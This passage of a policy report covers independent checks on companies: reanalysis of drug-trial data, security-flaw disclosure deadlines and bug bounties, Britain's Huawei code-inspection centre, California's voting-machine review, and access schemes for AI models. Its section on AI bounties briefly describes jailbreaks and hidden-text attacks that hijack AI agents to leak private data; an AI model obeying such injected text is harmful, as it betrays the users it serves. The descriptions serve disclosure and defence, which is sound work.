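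Governments stockpiled oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, in case of an influenza pandemic. They hoped it would prevent complications such as pneumonia as well as shorten the illness. Much of the evidence on complications came from a company-funded analysis of ten trials, eight of which had never appeared in full in a journal. In 2009 reviewers from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, asked Roche for the data. Roche handed over the full study reports only in 2013, after a public campaign led by the BMJ.

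Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, based their review on these reports and regulators' comments rather than journal articles. They had no dataset of individual patients to reanalyse. They found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It didn't reduce hospital admissions, and it made nausea and vomiting more common. The effort had taken almost five years.

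The review didn't end the argument. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes general agreement that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day. The Cochrane reviewers don't think it does so by acting on the virus, but researchers sponsored by Roche do. Access to the reports showed what the trials had found, but those trials hadn't been designed to test whether the drug saves lives, and no randomised trials could settle that question. Observational studies suggest that it saves lives among severely ill patients, and the article still recommends keeping stockpiles.

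### A bone-growth protein for spinal surgery

YODA's first case was Medtronic's rhBMP-2, a protein that surgeons use to make vertebrae fuse. Critics had said that published studies understated its harms, possibly including cancer. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) compares the two independent analyses.

YODA chose teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. In December 2011 it gave both teams the records of 2,091 patients from 17 trials, along with the protocols and Medtronic's internal summaries. The teams had no contact with each other and could question the company only through YODA. A company representative was among the reviewers who commented on the drafts. Both teams published in June 2013, 18 months after they received the data.

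York combined all types of spinal surgery and found that patients who received the protein were 12 percent more likely to have fused vertebrae after two years. They also had slightly less pain, but the difference was too small to matter clinically. Oregon analysed each type of surgery separately and found no significant difference in fusion. Splitting the patients left fewer in each group, which makes a small benefit harder to detect.

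Oregon reported that the risk of cancer after two years was 3.45 times as high with the protein. York didn't report a figure for that point. Both teams estimated that the risk was nearly double by four years, but the estimates were so uncertain that chance could explain them. York advised doctors to explain the benefits and risks to patients and let them choose. Oregon found it hard to identify any clear reason to use the product.

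Low and colleagues, who include YODA's founders, see this as a reason to give data to more than one team. It also means that an outside check may not produce a single verdict, even when both teams are competent and have the same records.

### How often reanalyses change the conclusion

GSK's disclosures followed a lawsuit and negotiations, Roche's followed a campaign, and Medtronic invited the reviewers in, so none of these checks began with a routine request to a platform. Researchers had chosen all three products because they already had doubts about them, so the cases can't show how often trials are wrong.

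In 2014 Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues published a survey in JAMA of every reanalysis of trial data they could find, which came to only 37. Of these, 13 (35 percent) led to a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat, or how many. Nine of the 13 supported treating more patients, so reanalysis doesn't always count against a drug.

These reanalyses do not show that a third of trials have the wrong conclusion, because people tend to reanalyse results they doubt, and journals may prefer a reversal to a confirmation. Most of the reanalyses also involved at least one of the original authors. Some applied a new method to old data, which can change a conclusion even if nobody made an error.

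Florian Naudet and colleagues later took a less selective approach, asking for the data behind 37 trials in the BMJ and PLOS Medicine, which both require authors to share their data. They obtained data for 17 trials and fully reproduced the main results of 14. Two others contained errors that didn't alter the conclusions, and one paper gave too little detail to repeat the analysis. This is reassuring about those 17 trials, but the other 20 may be less reliable.

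### Costs, pooled analyses and deterrence

Critics can point out that CSDR's first 11 years led to publications from only 129 projects. The total cost of the companies' platforms, including the lawyers, reviewers and secure computers, does not seem to be public. Published costs for parts of the work are modest. Preparing one publicly funded British trial for sharing took staff 50 hours and cost £3,185, while another took 39.5 hours and cost £2,540. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that the US National Cancer Institute spent about $130,000 to adapt its system for more studies, and then about $17,000 to add one study.

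A long list of trials that nobody requests is therefore less wasteful than it seems, especially at CSDR, which prepares the data after researchers have signed an agreement. Low yields also occur outside drug companies. At BioLINCC, a US government repository, 30 percent of the 370 requests between 2000 and 2016 led to a paper.

Better incentives might get more out of the same data. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* notes that many shared datasets still go unused, and that universities reward the number of papers more than transparency. When organisers offered cash prizes for new findings from SPRINT, a large blood pressure trial, they received 143 entries. Releasing data sooner might also help. For the heart and metabolic trials on CSDR in 2017, the median time from the end of a trial to the release of its data was 79 months.

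There is good evidence that pooled analyses can answer questions that single trials can't. In *Data reuse in global health*, a South African analyst describes a study of malnutrition and treatment outcomes in more than 11,000 children, which depended on combining records from across Africa. Other interviewees describe findings that shaped treatment guidelines and national policy. These are participants' own accounts and don't show how often reuse has such effects.

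Demand for trial data and plans to share it are both growing. Vivli reported a 33 percent rise in approved proposals between its 2024 and 2025 annual meetings. CTTI's *28% of trials report in ClinicalTrials.gov plans to share individual participant data* shows an increase from 17 percent of American trials that began in 2018 to 28 percent of those that began in 2023. However, earlier research found that sponsors' plans often didn't match what they later shared.

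Defenders also argue that access deters misreporting. A company that expects outsiders to check its results has a reason to report them accurately, so access could be valuable even if hardly anyone uses it. Study 329 shows that exposure can be embarrassing. But deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught, which is tiny. By August 2019, researchers had published only two reanalyses of data from CSDR, which listed around 3,000 trials. Companies can also decline to list a trial, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so.

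Nobody seems to have tested the deterrence argument directly. A search of the research up to 2020 found only two studies of the impact of papers based on shared trial data, and both measured citations. *How do we measure the costs, benefits, and harms of sharing data*, a plan for a wider review, warns that people may take the benefits for granted. Naudet's results are consistent with compulsory sharing making authors more careful, but he had no comparison group, and careful authors may be more willing to share. A better test would compare how closely companies' papers followed their protocols before and after the companies began sharing data, and would include companies that never shared data for comparison. Even then, the effect of sharing would be hard to separate from that of the stricter trial registration rules introduced in the same years.

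## Security flaws: disclosure deadlines, bounties and nondisclosure terms

Reviewers waited about four years for Roche's reports on Tamiflu and could do little without them. Security researchers usually depend less on the company, because they can test a phone they own or a program they have downloaded, and may find a flaw without asking its maker. The dispute is then over when to publish the flaw.

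Testing an online service means sending requests to someone else's computers, which can break anti-hacking laws. Researchers therefore want the company's permission, and some companies give it only to those who agree not to disclose the flaws they find.

### From a private report to publication

*Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces Kendra Albert's summary of the 1990s debate over publishing security flaws. Some researchers argued that vendors would fix flaws only if someone made the flaws public. Companies replied that publication helped attackers exploit flaws that had no fix yet. The compromise was coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes it after the vendor has had time to repair it.

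The researcher sends the vendor a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The vendor confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is, and then writes, tests and releases a patch. The flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so customers can check whether they are protected. Finally, the researcher publishes the technical details.

If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and then try to reach the vendor. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes the flaw 45 days after the first report, even if there is no patch. It also negotiates publication dates with vendors, and may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw or later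 if the repair means changing an established technical standard.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's own products and other companies', gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor meets that deadline, the team waits up to 30 more days before publishing the details, so that people can install the patch. Since July 2025, the team has also announced the vendor, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025).

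### What a deadline does

As long as a flaw stays secret, leaving it unfixed does the vendor little harm, and the engineers who could fix it have other work to do. A publication date gives the vendor a reason to act, because customers will otherwise learn that it knew about the flaw and did nothing. In 2007 Schneier wrote that private reporting remains a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

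Jonathan Leitschuh used the threat of publication against Zoom, the video-calling company, after finding a flaw that affected millions of Mac users. According to a 2020 investigation by the security magazine CSO, Zoom offered him money through the platform Bugcrowd if he signed a nondisclosure agreement. He refused and gave the company 90 days to fix the flaw. Zoom did not release a patch in time, so he published his findings, and the company fixed the flaw after a burst of bad press. Publishing an unpatched flaw, however, exposes users who had no say in the dispute.

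Vendors mostly meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy* puts the rate at 97.7 percent around the start of 2020. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists every flaw the team has reported in 2026, and the deadline had passed for 46 of them by 3 November.

| Time since the report | Flaws fixed or otherwise closed | Share of the 46 |
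|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 15 | 33% |
| Within 60 days | 21 | 46% |
| Within 90 days | 37 | 80% |

Vendors closed three more four to eleven days late. The other six were still open, and five of those were in Google's own Android or Pixel products.

The fall from 97.7 to 80 percent may not mean much, because the 2026 figure covers few flaws and few vendors. Neither figure can prove that deadlines speed up repairs, since there is no comparison group of vendors without deadlines. But 16 of the 37 repairs made on time came in the last 30 days before the deadline, which may mean that some vendors plan their work around it.

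### Shorter deadlines and overloaded maintainers

Project Zero is about to give vendors less time. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives three AI-related reasons. First, attackers now find flaws faster, and several people are more likely to find the same one. Second, attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for 30 days gives users a false sense of secrecy. Third, the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each.

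*Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports Project Zero's new limits. Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software, announced shorter deadlines three days after Project Zero. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) gives the same concern about several people finding one flaw. The details are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, though it may go ahead if the vendor doesn't respond or seems unlikely to act.

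| Who found the flaw | Default deadline in December 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC (as coordinator) | 45 days | |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 days from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From January 2027, 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws, 45 days for others |
| OpenAI | None | |

Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so it disagrees with Silvanovich about whether that delay helps. The delay protects people who are slow to update if less skilled attackers need the written explanation to exploit a flaw. But if attackers can immediately work out an exploit from any patch, the delay mostly keeps information from defenders. Silvanovich calls instant exploitation a reasonable but imperfect assumption, which leaves some room for Anthropic's view.

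Shorter deadlines also depend on someone having time to write the patches. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, had patched 629 of them, or 12 percent. In May, figures relayed by Openwall (2026) showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6 percent. Some reports were too recent to have been acted on, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers are receiving more reports than before. Anthropic tries to agree a manageable pace with each project before sending it many reports at once.

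A deadline is also less effective if the finder doesn't keep to it. In June the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit.

Anthropic publishes a record of flaws it can't yet describe. For each one, it posts a hash, a short code computed from the full report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but when Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Evaluators who have to keep a finding secret for a time could use the same method to prove afterwards what they had found.

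### Bounties and safe harbour

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for reports of security flaws, on terms it sets. Katie Moussouris persuaded Microsoft and the Pentagon to start paying bounties. Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, an interview with her, reports that Apple and others now offer $2 million or more for the most serious flaws.

Many companies run their bounties through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which receives reports and may help to assess them. The company publishes a scope listing the systems researchers may test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, for example, exclude tricking employees and overloading a network. Only the first person to report a flaw qualifies for a reward, and only if the company changes its code or settings as a result. Anyone who registers can join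 a public programme, but private programmes require an invitation. Bugcrowd told CSO in 2020 that 90 percent of its bounties were private.

Most programmes also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. GitHub, for instance, promises not to sue or call the police over accidental or good-faith violations. Bugcrowd labels a company's promise as full or partial, depending on whether it meets a standard set of requirements, according to the platform's *Disclose.io and Safe Harbor*.

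These promises have limits. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told CSO that many companies keep the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher qualifies. A company also can't make promises for prosecutors, or for another firm whose systems the researcher happened to reach. GitHub partly addresses the risk from other firms by sharing a report's details with them only after they have agreed not to take legal action.

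Companies can also use safe harbour to keep researchers silent. In 2020 the magazine CSO found that PayPal offered it only to people who joined its private programme on HackerOne and agreed not to publish without written approval. PayPal didn't respond to the magazine. HackerOne's co-founder, Alex Rice, said the platform removes companies that take unreasonable punitive action against researchers and had just removed one.

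Bounties also attract people who submit AI output without checking it. The developers of curl, a widely used free data-transfer tool, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Anthropic's bounty requires a working demonstration with every report, and the company may dismiss AI-written reports that are false or only theoretical. Such rules save staff from reading worthless reports, but they may also exclude a researcher who has found a real weakness and can't fully demonstrate it.

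### Who may authorise publication

HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, revised in July 2026, let each company choose how much control it has over publication.

| Company's choice | When a researcher may publish |
|---|---|
| Default | Within 30 days of a request, if the company has resolved the flaw and doesn't object |
| Mutual agreement | Only if the company formally approves |
| Disabled | Never, under the standard terms |
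| Private programme | "Strict non-disclosure by default" |

HackerOne has a "last resort" option for researchers whom a company ignores. If they have asked to publish and followed up at least every 30 days, they may publish after 180 days without a reply, unless the company's own policy forbids it. A company can still block publication under this rule by replying with a refusal.

Under Bugcrowd's terms, if a company has not chosen a disclosure policy, no report may be "publicly disclosed at any time unless the Program Owner has otherwise consented". Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure as the default for new public programmes, but even then the company must agree to the date and the level of detail.

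On both platforms, confidentiality can also cover reports the company has rejected. A company can decide that a flaw is out of scope, pay nothing, leave it unfixed and still forbid the researcher to mention it. Bugcrowd advises researchers to report an out-of-scope flaw directly to the company if they want to keep the right to publish it. CERT/CC tells researchers to consider the legal effect of a nondisclosure agreement before they report anything.

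It is hard to find out how often nondisclosure terms keep a flaw secret, because a successful agreement leaves no public trace. The best-known disputes, such as Leitschuh's with Zoom, involve people who refused to sign. Project Glasswing is one documented case of enforced silence, and it involved many flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, an unreleased model that is good at finding security flaws. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that until May 2026 these partners had to keep their findings to themselves and couldn't warn other organisations that might have the same flaws.

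According to Anthropic, quoted in Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality, and the company relaxed the terms as the programme matured. That is plausible, since a company may not want outsiders to know how many security flaws its software has, but the organisations left without a warning had no part in the agreement. Quartz (2026) reports that the new terms allow partners to share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure.

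### The critics and the platforms

*Bounty Everything*, a report by Ellis and Stevens for the research institute Data & Society, draws on interviews with bug bounty hunters, who described programmes that welcome a diverse workforce but deny it the job security and access that regular security staff have. In *Report Launch*, Stevens summed up the result as an industry that "encloses flaws" and relies on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems.

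Moussouris, who once worked for HackerOne, similarly complains that researchers work with no guarantee of pay and that whoever finds a flaw second gets nothing. The first finder has signed an agreement, but the second has no payment to lose and may publish out of frustration, which weakens the secrecy the company paid for. If AI makes it more common for several people to find the same flaw, buying one person's silence will be worth even less to a company.

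She also says that her consultancy often sees "a big pile of unfixed bugs" at well-funded companies. She helped write ISO 29147, an international standard on handling flaws, which calls for guidance to reach the people affected. In her view, mandatory nondisclosure contradicts that standard.

The platforms dispute some of this. Rice told CSO that bounty hunters are not employees. He defended private programmes as a way for cautious companies to start with a few researchers before inviting reports from everyone, but conceded that this approach suits only some organisations. His argument is a good reason to start privately, but it doesn't explain why a researcher should stay silent after the company has fixed the flaw or decided not to fix it.

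### What the law adds

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Companies can still sue, states can still prosecute under their own laws, and the department can change its policy. Britain's government has promised researchers a statutory defence, according to Computer Weekly. France has protected researchers since 2016, but only if they report the flaw to the national cybersecurity agency and nobody else.

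The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products.

Moussouris objects that every additional person who knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. The EU replies that it doesn't ask for working attack code or a deep technical explanation, but a spy could work out where to look from the product's name alone. The Act bars vendors from hiding an attack from the authorities, though it gives researchers no right to publish.

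### Bounties at AI developers

The large AI developers have copied this approach, mostly for ordinary security flaws. Anthropic's bounty on HackerOne, under terms dated May 2026, covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes harmful or false answers and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Researchers can send these to a separate email address.

OpenAI (2026) added a public safety bounty in March. It pays for attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's AI agent, for example by making it leak private information. The attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope here too. Google recognises four types of prompt attack and accepts three in its bounty. It sends reports about prohibited content elsewhere.

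One reason for the exclusion may be that a company can't patch a model's behaviour like a line of code. Developers do sometimes pay for serious jailbreaks, but in closed programmes. OpenAI, for instance, runs private campaigns on biological risks. Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a method that reliably defeated an unreleased system's safeguards on many topics (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The findings that matter most to the public therefore tend to come from programmes where the developer chooses the researchers.

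Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose what they find, but asks them not to tell anyone until it gives written permission. Its bounty terms set no deadline for giving that permission for flaws in its own systems, although it plans to give other companies 30 days to fix a serious flaw.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system for AI, with standard reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than security flaws and protect researchers from legal action, and a shared way to pass each report to every developer it affects. Sharing reports matters because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

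In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know where to send a report. Three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed publication. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, but most didn't ask for details developers need to reproduce a problem, such as the model's version or how the user had accessed it. They found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors, so a researcher who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a form for each company.

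The team then built a single form with six required fields. Researchers first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence. If it involves such images, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities. Otherwise, it produces a machine-readable report that the researcher can download or send to several developers, government agencies and public databases at once. The system keeps no copy by default, so there is no central store of unfixed flaws for an attacker to steal.

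Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes of the form with security researchers who had real flaws to report, but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also sets no date after which the researcher may publish, and that deadline is a security researcher's main source of leverage. Sending a report to several organisations at once may replace some of that pressure, since a developer can't easily hide a flaw that its competitors and a government agency already know about.

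## Inspecting vendors' source code under government supervision

Most bounty hunters see only how a product behaves. A government that depends on foreign equipment for its telephone network may also want to read the source code that programmers wrote for it. Britain arranged this for equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and published unusually detailed results.

### The centre in Banbury

In 2005, Huawei won a major contract to supply Britain's national telephone network. Under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Capacity Media's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei* reports that Huawei owns and pays for the centre, which has about 40 staff vetted by British intelligence. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, directs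 the centre's technical work.

In 2013, a parliamentary committee complained that Huawei's employees were policing their own company at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC). The committee wanted GCHQ staff to do the testing, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Security Adviser To Review Huawei Cell*. The government left the centre inside Huawei but set up an oversight board in 2014. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) includes the board's rules. The head of the NCSC chairs the board, a Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members include officials and network operators. Members try to agree, but GCHQ has the final say. GCHQ also leads the appointment of the centre's senior managers.

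The centre's staff need the same security clearance as intelligence officers. New recruits work under escort until they get it, which typically takes six months. In 2017 three people failed the check after starting work and had to leave.

Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre through its budget, hiring, choice of products or supplies. They found only minor problems. In 2019, for example, Huawei received three reports, all about low-impact flaws, before the NCSC or the operators did. The auditors did not assess the quality of the testing or whether the overall arrangement made sense.

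Huawei supplied source code, equipment and technical information. The centre's staff examined some products individually and others together, in a copy of an operator's network. The products were too large and complex to check by reading alone, so the staff also built software to scan them. The NCSC wanted the staff to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

The centre told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about flaws at the same time, whereas in ordinary vulnerability disclosure the vendor hears first. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei might have to wait for the full details while the operators protected themselves, as happened in 2019.

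### Matching the code to the network

Telephone equipment doesn't run source code directly. A program called a compiler first translates it into a binary, the instructions that the machine follows. If Huawei had shown inspectors one version and installed another, even a perfect review would have revealed nothing about the British network. The centre therefore tried to establish binary equivalence, in four steps:

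1. Obtain all the source code, along with the tools and settings that Huawei used to build the product.
2. Build the product independently from that code.
3. Compare the result with the version that Huawei distributes to customers.
4. Explain any differences.

The two binaries don't have to be identical, because a build can introduce harmless differences, such as the build time. A match shows only that the inspectors read the right code, not that the code is secure.

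The centre's first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei had not sent all the code. The board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that a team at headquarters had been extracting only the code for features British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and replaced all earlier deliveries during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

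The inspectors had therefore worked with incomplete code for years. During that time, the board's *2016 Annual Report* still concluded that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated".

Even with the full code, the centre struggled to rebuild the products. It chose four for a pilot, and by July 2018 it could reproduce one, a piece of broadband equipment. British operators couldn't install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. In its *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the board blamed Huawei's disorderly build process. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same source code.

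By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, but Huawei was still treating each match as a special project. Each match also covered only one version. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators had five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and the centre had to analyse each one.

### What the inspectors found

| Report | Products examined in the previous year | Builds matched | Board's conclusion |
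|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | 1 | Only limited assurance that risks had been mitigated |
| 2019 | 39 | 1 | Limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2020 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | 8 | Specific problems fixed; no overall improvement in quality |

The 2019 report gives the most detail. The centre compared how two versions of the software for a 4G base station used OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts connections. The older version contained 70 full copies of the library and 304 partial ones, from many different releases. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, programmers have to find and fix every affected copy. The newer version had only 6 full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

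The centre also looked for a common programming error, copying data into a space that is too small for it. An attacker can exploit this to overwrite neighbouring memory and sometimes take control of the machine. Huawei's own rules required functions that check the size first. In software that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11 percent of direct calls to copy memory and 22 percent of direct calls to copy text used unsafe functions. In some places, programmers had redefined a safe function to call an unsafe one, which made the code appear to follow the rules. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were deliberately hiding bad practice.

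The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects, but this did not rule out a back door, a deliberately planted hidden way in. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and a planted flaw can look like a mistake. An attacker can use an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one, so poor engineering was a security risk whatever Huawei intended.

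The number of flaws found is a poor guide to whether the products were getting better or worse. It rose significantly in 2019, but the NCSC attributed the increase to the centre's growing skill and to a few very badly written components.

Huawei repaired specific problems, though one repair in 2019 added a command that could switch off other protections. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported. It also worked with operators to replace or update circuit boards that relied on an outdated operating system, although a quarter of the affected boards still needed work at the end of that year. But the oversight board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that the general quality of the software had not improved.

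### The 5G ban and the end of public reports

The inspections did not lead directly to the ban on Huawei in 5G. In January 2020, after two reports that offered only limited assurance, the NCSC still thought Britain could manage the risk by restricting where operators used Huawei's equipment. It changed its advice after the United States tightened its trade sanctions that May.

The NCSC explained that the sanctions could stop Huawei from sending equipment and designs to its own evaluation centre. Huawei would also have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or develop new chips with untested tools. The NCSC had little confidence that Huawei could do this safely, given the company's record of poor engineering, and said the centre might be unable to assess the results. In July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the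 end of 2027. That November, the centre moved into a separate company, still indirectly owned by Huawei, to escape the sanctions.

The removal became a legal requirement in October 2022, when the UK government sent directions to 35 telecoms providers. Its *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* still allows some Huawei equipment outside 5G. Providers may use it only after an evaluation, and only if they reasonably consider they have dealt with the risk.

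Britain therefore still needs someone to inspect Huawei's products, but no annual report on the results seems to have been published since 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relays a newspaper report that Nadine Dorries, then the minister responsible, had decided not to publish, although work continued in Banbury. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government has closed the oversight board and replaced it with internal arrangements. It is unclear how much work the centre still does.

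Outsiders also struggle to find out whether operators are obeying the ban. In March 2026 someone asked Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, whether the four largest mobile companies had met each deadline. Ofcom replied in *5G compliance* (2026) that it did not hold this information and that the government department would hold it.

### California's voting machines

California carried out a much more public inspection in 2007. Its secretary of state, Debra Bowen, who decided which voting systems counties could use, hired the University of California to examine systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The computer scientists Matt Bishop and David Wagner led the work. Some teams read the vendors' source code, while others attacked working machines, studied the documentation or tested access for disabled voters. The findings of the teams that attacked the machines didn't depend on whether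 the vendors had supplied the right code.

The teams had only a few weeks, because Bowen had to settle the rules six months before the February 2008 primary. They found serious flaws in all three systems. The team that read Diebold's code concluded that someone with brief access to one machine could install malicious software, which might then spread to other machines and change votes across a county.

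Bowen published the reports within days of receiving them but kept the attack instructions in confidential annexes. On 3 August she withdrew approval from all three systems and reapproved them with conditions. Counties could use no more than one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen per polling place on election day, mainly for voters with disabilities. Bowen also withdrew approval from the system of a fourth vendor, ES&S, which had submitted it too late for the review.

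The vendors objected that the tests were unrealistic because the teams had source code and unrestricted access to the machines, with no poll workers watching. This is a fair criticism of any estimate of an attack's likelihood, but it doesn't disprove the flaws. A dishonest employee of a vendor or an election office could have had similar access.

### Visiting a vendor's own room

Some vendors invite governments to inspect code on the vendor's terms. Since 2003, Microsoft's Government Security Program has let officials from more than 40 countries and international organisations read source code for Windows and other products, online or at centres in places such as Redmond and Brussels.

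The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after the American government ordered its agencies to remove the company's software. Visitors can choose between a general briefing and a closer study of the source code. They can also rebuild the software and compare it with the version customers receive.

Such a visit can answer a narrow question, such as whether a program sends private files to its maker. An official can find the relevant code and see which files it selects. If the vendor allows a rebuild, the official can also confirm that customers have the version inspected.

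But a visitor can't rule out a back door in the product. Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, and a few officials can't check them all during a visit. The Huawei centre had about 40 people working full-time with their own tools and was still finding serious flaws after nine years. Antivirus software also updates itself constantly, so Kaspersky could send customers different code the day after an inspection, much as an AI developer could change a model after a test.

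These rooms also leave little public evidence, because the vendor decides whom to admit and the visitors rarely publish what they found. Readers can tell from the number of governments that have signed up that access exists, but not whether anyone has checked the code thoroughly.

Inspecting a vendor's source code can't rule out that a government will later force the vendor to misuse its access to customers' computers. When the United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, one of its reasons was that the Russian government could force the company to do this.

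### What decides the value of an inspection

An inspector needs complete code, but may not notice that some is missing. The Huawei centre discovered that code was missing when it tried to build the products, because a program usually won't build properly without all its parts. Rebuilding is therefore worth trying early, since it tests both whether the code is complete and whether it matches the installed version.

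The vendor partly controls the inspectors' tools and time even when the government directs the work. In 2020 the hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests. The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the delays had not harmed the inspections. It was more worried about an unspecified contractual matter that had, in practice, limited the NCSC's choice of which products to examine.

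Publication can put pressure on a vendor. In 2016 the centre wrote a report on the faults in Huawei's build process, and Huawei rejected the findings. The board began to describe the problems in public, and by early 2019 Huawei had accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion to improve its software. Private pressure from the government and operators was also growing, so publicity may not have been the only cause. The promise didn't lead to the overall improvement that the NCSC wanted.

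Even the published reports were incomplete. When a member of Parliament asked about 5G equipment that the centre had evaluated only after operators installed it, the government said details of what the centre had and had not examined were commercially sensitive (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*). An operator's customers could therefore learn that Huawei's engineering was poor, but not whether anyone had inspected the equipment they relied on.

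Finally, someone must be able to act on the findings. Bowen could restrict touchscreens within days because California's counties could use paper ballots instead. Britain had fewer alternatives, because in 2020 Huawei and Nokia were the only major suppliers of equipment for its fixed broadband networks. The NCSC said that in almost any other circumstances it would have recommended excluding Huawei's new equipment from these networks too, but it judged that relying on a single supplier would be more dangerous.

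## A Five Safes scheme for access to AI models

The same five controls can describe the arrangements for the inspectors in Banbury, the economists in a census laboratory and the teams that recheck drug trials, although their rules are very different. A company that develops AI models can use these controls too, once it has decided what each one should protect. In medicine and statistics the controls mainly protect records about people, but most of a model's secrets belong to its developer, such as the weights, the architecture (the model's internal layout) and the training methods. Other secrets could endanger the public if revealed, such as a reliable way round the model's safeguards. Researchers may also need to keep their test questions secret, because a test loses its value if the developer can train the model on them.

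### Projects and people

Developers usually decide which safety questions outsiders may study with non-public access. Yale's agreement with Johnson & Johnson suggests an alternative, in which an outside panel decides and the company advises on feasibility. For an AI model, the panel would consider whether the question concerns safety, whether public access is too limited to answer it, and whether the method could work. It would also need members who can tell whether the study itself is hazardous, for example when a team wants to measure how much a model can help someone design a pathogen. The developer could object that it no longer has the version the team wants, but not that it is already doing similar research or that the answer might embarrass it.

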